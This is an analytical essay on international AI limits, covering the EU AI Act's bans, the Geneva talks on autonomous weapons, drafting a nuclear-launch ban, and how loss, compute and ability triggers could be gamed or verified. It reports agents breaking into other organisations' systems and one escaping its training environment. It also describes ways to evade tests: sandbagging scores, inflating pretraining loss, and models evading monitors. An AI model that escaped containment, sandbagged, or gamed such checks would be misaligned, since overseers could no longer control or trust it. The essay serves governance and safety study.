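The UNESCO recommendation rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but it is not legally binding. All 193 states that then belonged to UNESCO adopted it, though the United States was not a member at the time. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, is a binding treaty, but it bans no use of AI. On bans, it only requires each party to consider whether it needs them.

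### Europe's prohibited practices

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act is much more concrete. It prohibits supplying or using AI to:

- manipulate people through subliminal or deceptive techniques in ways likely to cause significant harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty in ways likely to cause such harm
- score people on their social behaviour or personal traits, if the score leads to unjustified treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated setting
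- predict that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- build face-recognition databases by collecting pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras
- infer emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- deduce someone's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation, among other things, from their face or other biometric data
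- identify people at a distance in public places in real time, for police purposes.

Legislators narrowed the last ban considerably by adding exceptions. Police may scan a crowd's faces to look for missing people and for victims of abduction or trafficking, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes. They need permission from a judge or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start scanning and apply within 24 hours. National law must also allow the practice. The result is closer to a licensing system than to an outright ban, although it does prevent the police from scanning every street all the time.

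A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of €100 billion, the maximum is €7 billion. Each member state decides to what extent public authorities can be fined, which weakens an article aimed partly at the police.

The list of banned uses can grow. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which took effect only in July, added a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nude images, and on AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. An app sold for undressing people is an easy case for a regulator, but general image generators can often do the same unless their makers prevent it, so here a ban on a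 use comes close to a ban on a capability.

Article 5 works because, unlike most red lines, it has defined terms, regulators with legal powers, and a market that companies don't want to lose. It also applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe. But the AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them, so it doesn't cover a targeting system that a private contractor builds for an army. None of the banned practices concerns superintelligence, so a developer could comply with Article 5 and still train a model of any size, subject to the Act's other duties.

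### Weapons that choose their own targets

States discuss military uses separately in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This treaty from the early 1980s has its own protocol for each kind of weapon it restricts. A 1995 protocol banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them in war. The debate about autonomous weapons under the convention began in 2013, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and a Group of Governmental Experts has led it since 2017.

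The GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) works on a shared draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). The version of 18 December 2025 defines such a system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. Telling the weapon beforehand to look for tanks does not count as intervening, so that weapon is still covered. But the definition requires all three tasks, which leaves a wide gap. If software finds and selects the targets and a soldier presses a button for each strike, the weapon arguably falls outside the definition, even if the soldier takes only two seconds over each one.

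The draft then separates prohibited weapons from those that are only regulated. States may never use an autonomous weapon that is inherently indiscriminate, causes unnecessary suffering, or otherwise cannot comply with the law of war. They must also not use one whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. They should not make, buy or stockpile weapons that cannot be used lawfully, apart from a minimum quantity for training and developing countermeasures.

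All other autonomous weapons stay legal, subject to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To ensure that control, states should limit the types of target, the duration and area of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. They should be able to deactivate it in time and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission. They should restrict it to military objects, which would exclude both soldiers and civilians as targets.

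The draft's prohibitions add little, because a weapon that cannot comply with the law of war is already illegal. A state that wanted to look cooperative could accept all of them without changing its arsenal. The limits on area, duration and targets would be new, but the draft mostly words them with "should", which lawyers read as advice.

One delegation asked to go further and ban all weapons that don't allow human control and all unpredictable weapons, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wanted additions but considered the later draft report a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations.

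The December text has little on verification and provides for no inspectors. Each state would review its own weapons before using them and investigate its own incidents. States could also share experience voluntarily, if security and commercial secrecy allowed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates a later version to June 2026. According to a UN transcript, the group's chair told a preparatory meeting that the experts had adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September.

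### The night of 20 November

The experts' mandate was running out, so the convention's review conference in November had to decide what to do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to begin negotiating a binding protocol. Peru's ambassador, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

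Under the convention's consensus rule, however, any of the 128 parties can block a decision. Løvold (2026), a supporter of the treaty, describes the final night of talks in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. Russia and the United States had cut down the text over several days, and by about two in the morning delegates were considering a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions.

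The UN arms conference decided on 21 November that the expert group would "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. States will decide only after that whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The United States and Russia have both opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026). The United States had favoured voluntary norms instead of treaty prohibitions. Russia maintained that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against defence needs. Most other governments replied that existing law was not written with automated targeting in mind.

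The American and Russian argument has some force against the prohibitions in the December draft, which largely repeat existing law. It is much weaker against the practical limits. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not specify how long a machine may search for targets by itself, or over how large an area. Reasonable commanders could differ a hundredfold on those limits. The more likely motive is that both countries want fewer restrictions on developing these weapons, which is the explanation Associated Press gave in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

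Switzerland, which presided, called the result a significant step forward, and states had never before agreed to draft an instrument on the subject. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. Løvold concludes that serious governments will have to negotiate elsewhere. A group of states did so after the same convention produced only weak rules on landmines, negotiating the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 without the largest military powers. That treaty binds only its members, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could make them disreputable, but it would not directly restrain the armies most likely to build them in large numbers.

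### A promise about nuclear weapons

Only one restriction on military AI appears in an official text backed by both the United States and China, and it is one sentence long. When Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account. They also agreed that their countries should develop military AI prudently.

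The Global Call's organisers have since described the Lima statement as going further than it did. They say the two countries have already accepted a ban on handing "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, and elsewhere that they have agreed AI should never make decisions about nuclear use. The statement contains neither wording. It affirms the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it doesn't define that control or provide for any checks. The other seven states with nuclear weapons took no part, and Biden left office two months later.

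It still has some value, because it gives each side a public standard to hold the other to and gives later talks a starting point. Both sides also gave up very little, since neither president had wanted a machine to make that decision and neither had to change any equipment.

Guterres went further in an address to the Security Council on 24 November 2026. He said that human beings alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and called the potential integration of AI with nuclear command and communications "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He was warning against a state connecting AI to nearly every part of its nuclear forces, which it could do while still observing the Lima statement.

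### Drafting the ban

If the nuclear powers turned the promise into a treaty, a clause saying "no AI may decide to launch a nuclear weapon" would forbid almost nothing on its own, even though it sounds absolute.

The grammatical subject of the sentence is a machine, and a treaty cannot bind a machine. The experts in Geneva write in their own draft that the law of war imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals. The sentence therefore has to begin "No party shall". The ban must also cover installing such a system, because if parties promise only not to *use* it, the first proof of a violation may be a missile launch.

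The next difficulty is the word "AI", because a treaty that uses it could miss simple automated systems. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, known in the West as Dead Hand, which could send launch orders if the country's leaders had been killed. By most accounts it relied on sensors that detected nuclear explosions, and a few officers in a bunker had to take the final step. A handful of if-then rules could replace those officers. The EU's AI Act excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, and a treaty with a similar definition would allow a fully automatic Dead Hand. The treaty should say "automated system" and apply regardless of how the system works inside.

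In a ban on letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons, the hardest word to define is "decide". In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported that five American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack would hardly consist of five missiles and partly because ground radar showed nothing. He was able to overrule the machine because he could compare one source with another. If software had merged everything into a single verdict of "attack, 98 per cent certain", he would still have been formally in charge, but he would have had very little to base a judgement on. The US addressed this problem in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, promising to keep a human involved in actions critical to *informing* the president's decision as well as to carrying it out. A treaty could require that the person in charge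 sees the original readings. It should also specify that silence is not consent, because otherwise a party could build a system that launches unless someone objects in time.

A ban on machines launching nuclear weapons would not stop a weapon from changing its target after launch. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone meant to cross an ocean by itself. People would launch it, so it would comply with the ban even if it later switched to a different city. The ban therefore also needs to cover the choice of target. Drafters have to be careful about going further, because a rule against machines detonating a warhead would outlaw ordinary fuses.

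Even "nuclear weapon" is uncertain. Russia's Iskander and China's DF-26 missiles can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead. If a party automated the firing of the conventional version, it would need only to change the warhead. With all these repairs, the article might read:

> No party shall install or use any automated system, whatever its technical design, that can by itself order the launch of a missile or other vehicle able to carry a nuclear warhead, or choose or change its target. A launch order is valid only if a person with legal authority gives it for that occasion, after seeing both the original sensor readings and any automated assessment of them. Silence or loss of contact does not count as an order.

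This forbids an unstaffed Dead Hand, a launch by default, and a drone that chooses which city to attack. Each fix also makes the article harder to sign. The clause on missiles restricts conventional forces that the parties may want to automate, and the clause on sensor readings regulates what happens inside command posts, which are among a nuclear state's most secret places.

A state could also comply with the article in form only. Its president might have six minutes to decide, with the raw data on one screen and a machine's high-confidence recommendation on another, and look only at the recommendation. A minimum time for deliberation would help, but a government that expects to lose its missiles in that time is unlikely to accept one.

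## What indicator should trigger tighter limits?

A ban on a particular use can stay the same however capable AI becomes, but a ceiling is harder to fix in advance because the right level depends on how near the danger is, and governments disagree about that. A trigger lets them sign despite the disagreement, because they only have to agree on what evidence would bring in tighter limits. A government that thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept strict limits that depend on evidence it doesn't expect to see soon, and a more worried government gets its limits if the evidence appears.

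A good trigger would *track the danger*, going off when, and only when, AI becomes more dangerous. It would *give warning*, so that the new limits take effect before anyone has built the dangerous system. A rival could *check* it without relying on the other side's word. It would also *resist gaming*, which is hard to achieve. Developers normally want their models to score as high as possible, but if a high score brings a halt, they will want a model that looks weak in the test and works well afterwards.

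Five indicators have serious support: training compute, tests of ability, pretraining loss, the share of AI research done by AI, and incidents. None does all four things well.

### Training compute

Most of the proposed ceilings are based on the number of operations in a training run. This indicator gives early warning because a developer knows the number before the run begins. In principle, inspectors could also check it from the number of chips used and how long they ran.

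But training compute is becoming a less reliable indicator of danger. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A trigger at 10²⁶, the figure in California's law, would have missed them. Outside analysts had assumed much larger training runs, so a rival relying on their estimates would have misjudged how close Anthropic was to that threshold. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, says that much of the speed-up in AI research seems to come from using computing more efficiently, which a count of operations doesn't measure.

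States could lower the threshold to account for better methods. But a threshold low enough to catch every efficient model would already have been crossed, so the agreement would simply impose a low limit from the start.

### Tests of ability

AI companies already use tests as triggers for their own decisions. Some have published safety frameworks that list in advance the abilities that would be too risky without enough safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One such ability is helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons. To test for it, a developer might have novices simulate the main steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and compare how often they succeed.

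No other indicator tracks the danger so directly, but it is hard to choose the score that should trigger tighter limits. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that test scores can rank models but cannot show how far apart they are, so a small rise in score may reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero is transformative. A trigger that waits until AI can complete half of a set of month-long research tasks, like the one in the imaginary treaty, might therefore come far too late. If a system succeeded at one task in fifty and its owner could easily recognise the successes, the owner could run it thousands of times and keep the good results.

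A trigger also needs tests that today's models fail, and these are becoming scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its abilities fall short of a dangerous level. They cannot show this with a test that every new model passes. The essay suggests using unsolved problems, such as the open problems in the FrontierMath collection.

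Unsolved mathematical problems would work well as a treaty trigger, because a developer cannot train a model on an answer that doesn't exist yet, and a rival's mathematicians can check a proof themselves. OpenAI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem would have publicly set off such a trigger, but only because OpenAI published it. A secret state project could withhold its proofs. Mathematical skill is also at best indirect evidence that a system can design a weapon or escape control.

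Ordinary tests are also easy to game. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 40 percentage points lower on competition mathematics at its lowest reasoning setting than at its highest, so a developer could make a model look much weaker just by changing a setting. With more effort, a developer could train the model to fail on certain subjects. Inspectors would have to run the tests themselves and have time to draw out the model's full ability, which they could do only after the model already existed.

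### How pretraining loss works

Pretraining loss avoids some of these problems. It is a single number that developers can measure throughout a training run, before they teach the model to answer or refuse questions.

During pre-training, a model reads a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss depends on the probability *p* that it gave to the token that actually came next. For a text of N tokens:

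- loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N
- perplexity = e^loss

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the model gives the right token a probability p of 1, that token adds nothing to the loss. The lower p is, the more the token adds.

Suppose a text begins with "The" and continues "inspectors counted the chips":

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | −ln p |
|---|---|---|
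| inspectors | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| counted | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| the | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| chips | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The last column adds up to 4.60, so the loss is 4.60 ÷ 4 = 1.15 and the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. This means the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 3.2 equally likely tokens. A better model that gave "inspectors" a probability of 0.20, and the other words the same probabilities as before, would have a loss of 0.98 and a perplexity of 2.7.

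Developers measure the loss on *held-out* text, which the model has not seen in training, because a model could score well on its training text by memorising it. Loss and perplexity always rank models in the same order, so a limit on one is also a limit on the other. OpenAI calls the loss "log-perplexity".

### OpenAI's proposal

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) proposed on 22 November that developers adopt this number as a shared measure. He argues that the many techniques for building AI systems mostly use an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. If he is right, progress in prediction should show how far AI as a whole has come.

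Pachocki supported the idea by publishing OpenAI's loss scores, which companies usually keep secret because they show competitors where a company stands. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models are below 0.8. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they understand what their models are doing and have better tools for monitoring them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, laboratories would also agree on ways to test models and check each other's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should take effect.

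Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later in their essay on keeping people in control of the future. They call for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each threshold. According to Constantin, they describe perplexity as OpenAI's closest approximation to a model's IQ. They would tie the first threshold to people's ability to monitor the models' behaviour. The essay gives no number or timetable and names no enforcer. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the essay a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

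That is a little harsh, because the essay also says that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control of the future to it. But if the company alone decides when the limits change, they are hard to distinguish from its own judgement about when to go ahead.

### How quickly the loss is falling

OpenAI's scores also show how much warning a limit on loss would give. In METR's analysis of the data, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted trend lines to the scores of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

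Pachocki expects the next transformative abilities to begin at 0.70. Getting there from 0.76 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The new rate may not last. The LessWrong user gw argues in gw's Shortform that METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation: OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. The turn in METR's trend line coincides with a model that Brockman described in those terms. If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has caught up. That would be reassuring about the trend, but less so about triggers, because a company could make little progress for two years and then several years' worth in a few months.

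The data have weaknesses too. Pachocki acknowledges that OpenAI measured the loss on a small amount of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, partly because recent models train more heavily on code and so predict it better. Don't Worry About the Vase considers this possible but doubts it.

On 5 December, METR noted that the prediction loss of OpenAI's models had departed from its earlier trend, while two indexes of ability had stayed on theirs, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation for the gap is that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

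In 2024 the two kinds of measure disagreed in the opposite direction. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, began rising 90 per cent faster that April. OpenAI's loss was barely falling at the time, so a limit on loss would not have detected the change.

### What the loss leaves out

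The main cause of that speed-up was probably *reinforcement learning*, a form of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. Developers used it to train models to reason through problems step by step. It happens after pretraining, so the pretraining loss cannot measure its effect.

This is the first of three objections in the reply from Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomes OpenAI's data, publishes Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and considers loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training. He thinks it has serious drawbacks as a limit. His comparisons use OpenAI's published losses and Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, and Faisal reports these figures:

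| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but differ by 22 points in ability. If developers had agreed not to go below a loss of 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet follow the same pattern on a smaller scale, with nearly the same loss but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

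Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's ability but not an upper one. This suggests that a very low loss is good evidence that a developer has, or could soon have, a powerful system, but a high loss is poor evidence that a system is weak. An agreement could reasonably tighten its limits when the loss falls below some figure, but it could not treat every model with a higher loss as safe.

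Pachocki wants limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", but it still matters which measurement takes precedence when they disagree, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3.

### How much would a limit on loss slow AI down?

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much AI would improve if developers kept the loss constant. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. For each one, Ivanov took the *base model*, the version produced by pre-training, and computed its loss on text that appeared after the models' training data ended. He then fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from that loss and the model's release date.

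At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The first rate is 52 per cent of the second, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. If the same holds for the leading companies, a cap on loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

It is very uncertain whether this holds for them, as Ivanov himself says. The leading companies' models are not open-weight. Under a cap, companies would also put the money they now spend on pre-training into whatever remained legal, so ability at a fixed loss would probably rise faster than before. But some past gains in post-training may have depended on better base models, which a cap would prevent.

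Another reason to think 52 per cent is too low is that Ivanov included only reasoning models, so his estimate leaves out the step from ordinary models to reasoning models. On Kaplan's figures, the score rose by 22 points between GPT-4o in May 2024 and o3 in April 2025, with almost no change in loss. Anthropic's index may not match Epoch's exactly, but that rise is about three times Ivanov's annual rate. A cap on loss would have done very little to slow AI in that year, and would do equally little in future if someone found another method as productive as reasoning.

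Halving the rate of progress would be valuable if governments and researchers used the extra time well. Ivanov notes that it is better than nothing and might be the right amount of slowing. But it would not be enough for a state that wants a guarantee against superintelligence.

### Making a model look worse

Kaplan's second objection, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026), is that developers could very easily evade a limit by making the loss look worse without making the model weaker. In Ivanov's extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite perplexity because it gives some tokens zero probability, yet it could be as capable as its developer liked.

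A less obvious trick would be enough, such as making the model treat one common token as almost impossible, so that each appearance of it adds 50 to the total loss. If the token makes up one in every 500 tokens of the test, the average loss rises by 50 ÷ 500 = 0.1. A model at 0.81 would then appear to score 0.91, level with GPT-4 from 2023, and the developer could remove the change after the test.

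Inspectors would catch this version easily if they looked at the loss on each token. They could also train a copy briefly on ordinary text before measuring its loss, since a spoiled model should recover quickly, unlike a weak one. Subtler methods might evade both checks, and nobody has had much reason to invent them yet because developers have always wanted a low loss.

Even honest developers would produce figures that a rival could not compare with its own. Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic measure loss on different data and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. One reason is that companies divide text into tokens differently. GPT-3 used about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. Larger tokens each carry more text and are harder to guess. If one model splits a document into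 1,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.90, its total loss is 900. Another model that predicts the document equally well but splits it into 900 tokens has an average loss of 1.00. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters solves this problem, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. OpenAI changed how it divides text between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that its published curve may not account for the change.

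Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards reinforcement learning. He thinks this could be the more dangerous way to make AI more capable, because a model that learns from rewards may find unintended ways of earning them. Anthropic's models practise in thousands of simulated tasks, called *environments*, and 凤凰网 reports Anthropic's evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic also worries that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

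Kaplan's most serious objection seems to be that a limit on pre-training alone would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might make AI less safe at the same level of ability. An agreement that also limited the computing used for reinforcement learning would reduce this incentive, but it would need a second limit and a second set of checks.

### Anthropic's alternative

Kaplan would replace the single limit with three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade the systems that monitor it, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the laboratories would verify the figures. Measuring evasion is sensible because Pachocki's limits would rise as monitoring improves, and a model that can evade the monitors undermines that arrangement whatever its loss.

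The speed-up of AI research is the indicator closest to what both companies say they fear, which is AI designing its successors faster than people can check them. In September, OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that AI does not yet improve itself without people, but that agents can do some tasks that would take skilled researchers several days. He asked governments to develop common ways to measure this progress.

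Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power among different kinds of work.

The share of research that AI does is an awkward number to put in an agreement, because its effect is far from proportional. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of the working time in a research project and finishes that part almost instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace. The project then goes 1 ÷ (1 − s) times as fast:

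- at 50 per cent, twice as fast
- at 80 per cent, five times as fast
- at 95 per cent, 20 times as fast
- at 99 per cent, 100 times as fast.

Real projects also wait for experiments to run, so the gains are smaller. But the calculation shows why most of the acceleration could come in the last few percentage points. It also shows why the figure most often quoted, that AI writes over 80 per cent of Anthropic's code, doesn't mean research goes five times as fast. Researchers spend only part of their time writing code, and choosing what to try and judging the results may take as long as before. A trigger should therefore measure the human time that remains or, better, how long comparable projects take from start to finish.

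This indicator could give early warning, since AI will presumably take over most of the work before it takes over all of it, but it is the hardest to check from outside. Satellite photographs of a data centre cannot show who had the idea for an experiment. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several independent organisations see internal systems and data much as its own risk teams do. A state would hesitate to give a rival's inspectors the same access, because it would reveal the state's research plans as well as its compliance. The number is also easy to manipulate through definitions, because a plan that an AI wrote and a researcher approved could be credited to either.

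Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a rule that would be triggered by the completion of a new model rather than by a measurement of the share. As Faisal describes the proposal, a laboratory that trained a model that advances the frontier would not use it for AI research for a set number of days. Someone would still have to decide which models advance the frontier.

### Incidents and OpenAI's pauses

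So far, incidents have slowed AI development more than any agreed numerical threshold has. In August 2026, the month after it disclosed its agents' break-ins, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It then stopped training and testing its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment and gained limited internet access. OpenAI says this second pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access.

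OpenAI alone judged that the events were serious enough to pause work, chose what to stop, and decided when it was safe to resume. No competitor had to pause with it, and no government could have stopped it from continuing. Between the two pauses, Lehane wrote that OpenAI would slow or stop work it could not make safe, as it had done before, and that the industry also needed shared standards for when to do so. According to Faisal, Anthropic made a comparable decision in late November, when it delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement.

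The pauses do show that a company can halt its most valuable work at short notice and survive. They also suggest that incidents are persuasive because a break-in, unlike a loss of 0.76, doesn't need interpreting, and because managers can't easily argue that a model is under control just after it has escaped.

Using incidents as a treaty trigger has two large drawbacks. They give warning only if a small accident comes before a disastrous one, and a system capable enough to plan might not have a small accident first. Incidents are also easy to hide. The victims of the July break-ins could have discovered them independently, but an outsider would have had little chance of learning of an escape inside OpenAI's own training system. If reporting such an event led to a compulsory halt, companies would have a strong reason not to look for one.

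Lehane supports a duty to notify the victims when a model gets past another organisation's security without permission and gains material access to its protected systems or confidential information, or damages them. That would cover the July break-ins but not an escape in which the model harmed nobody else, although an agreement needs this kind of early warning. OpenAI says it is developing a wider framework for reporting serious cases in which models act against their developers' intentions. To be useful to a treaty, such a framework would have to protect companies and staff who report promptly, and punish concealment more heavily than the incident itself.

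### Turning a number into a treaty term

The proposals about loss apply to laboratories rather than states. Kaplan says that under Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would adopt the common limits and commit not to cross them. Even if every American company did so, China would have made no commitment, and a company could change its mind without breaking any law. A treaty would require each government to promise that nobody under its jurisdiction, including its armed forces and intelligence services, would train a model past the limit.

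The parties would then need a common test. A joint body could commission new text in several languages, keep it sealed until the day of the test, and calculate the loss per character. OpenAI's private code would be unsuitable, because OpenAI would not show it to a rival and its own models may predict it unusually well. The choice of text may matter less than one would expect, since Ivanov got much the same result with web pages, code and a miscellaneous mixture, although individual datasets agreed less closely. The body would have to test the real base model, and the treaty would have to define that term. Otherwise a developer could do part of the pre-training after the official measurement and call it something else.

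Because a high loss does not prove that a model is weak, the treaty would also need a second indicator, such as a test of the finished model. Stricter limits would take effect if either indicator crossed its threshold. This rule would have caught both GPT-4.5 and o3, but it would also trigger stricter limits by mistake more often, since an error in either measurement would be enough.

Somebody also has to declare that the threshold has been crossed. If the United States and China must both agree to that, whichever is ahead can block it. It would be safer if the stricter limits took effect automatically once the testing body published its result, and the parties could suspend them only by agreement.

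The parties would also have to guess at what loss the danger begins. When OpenAI published its scores, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, according to Don't Worry About the Vase. The parties would then have to add a margin for delay. Suppose they decide that no model may reach 0.68, the lower end of Pachocki's range, before the stricter limits apply. Inspectors test every six months, and the limits take effect ninety days after a result, so up to nine months can pass between a model's reaching the trigger and the new limits. At the rate of the past year, the loss falls by about 0.12 in that time, so the trigger has to be at 0.80. OpenAI's newest models are already below that. At the slower rate of 2022 to 2025, a trigger of 0.70 would have been enough.

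## Can inspectors verify a limit on training?

Whatever limit the parties agree on, each will want proof that the other is keeping to it. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that any group of chips big enough to break an agreement must be monitored, and they divide the work into three tasks. Inspectors have to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, bring every new chip under monitoring, and find *hidden capacity*, meaning undeclared AI chips. The first two tasks look feasible if the parties accept intrusive methods. Hidden capacity is much harder to deal with, especially under a low ceiling.

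### Inside a declared data centre

A country that has signed the MIRI draft might have a data centre with 20,000 H100s. The owner declares that 19,000 of the chips are running an existing chatbot and that the other 1,000 are training a new model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which the draft allows under supervision. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s per chip, the training run would take about two weeks. The chatbot chips are the bigger worry, because if the owner secretly switched all of them to training, they would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 37 hours.

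Inspectors first check that the declared chips are present. They count them, compare the serial numbers with the declaration and install cameras to show that none leave. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says this could start immediately wherever a state lets inspectors in. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspection as established but invasive, and video tours directed by an auditor as slightly less established and slightly less invasive. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also considers inspections ready to use, but says they are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Cameras provide some of that monitoring, but they show only that the chips are in place, not what they are computing.

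Next, the inspectors have to tell training from inference. Traffic between servers is a useful clue, because chips that are training a model together exchange huge quantities of numbers after every step, while chatbot servers mostly pass text. Power use is another clue. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), researchers recorded the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100, during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings they hid episodes of training inside declared inference, as a cheat would. But measurement would be much messier in a data centre with thousands of chips than on one chip wired up for the purpose. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead records what passes between the whole data centre and the outside world, so that inspectors can compare it with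 the owner's account.

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference. Much of it consists of the model attempting tasks, which is inference, as *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out. Even if inspectors prove that a site runs only inference, the results may still be used for training, so inspectors would also have to find out what the inference is for.

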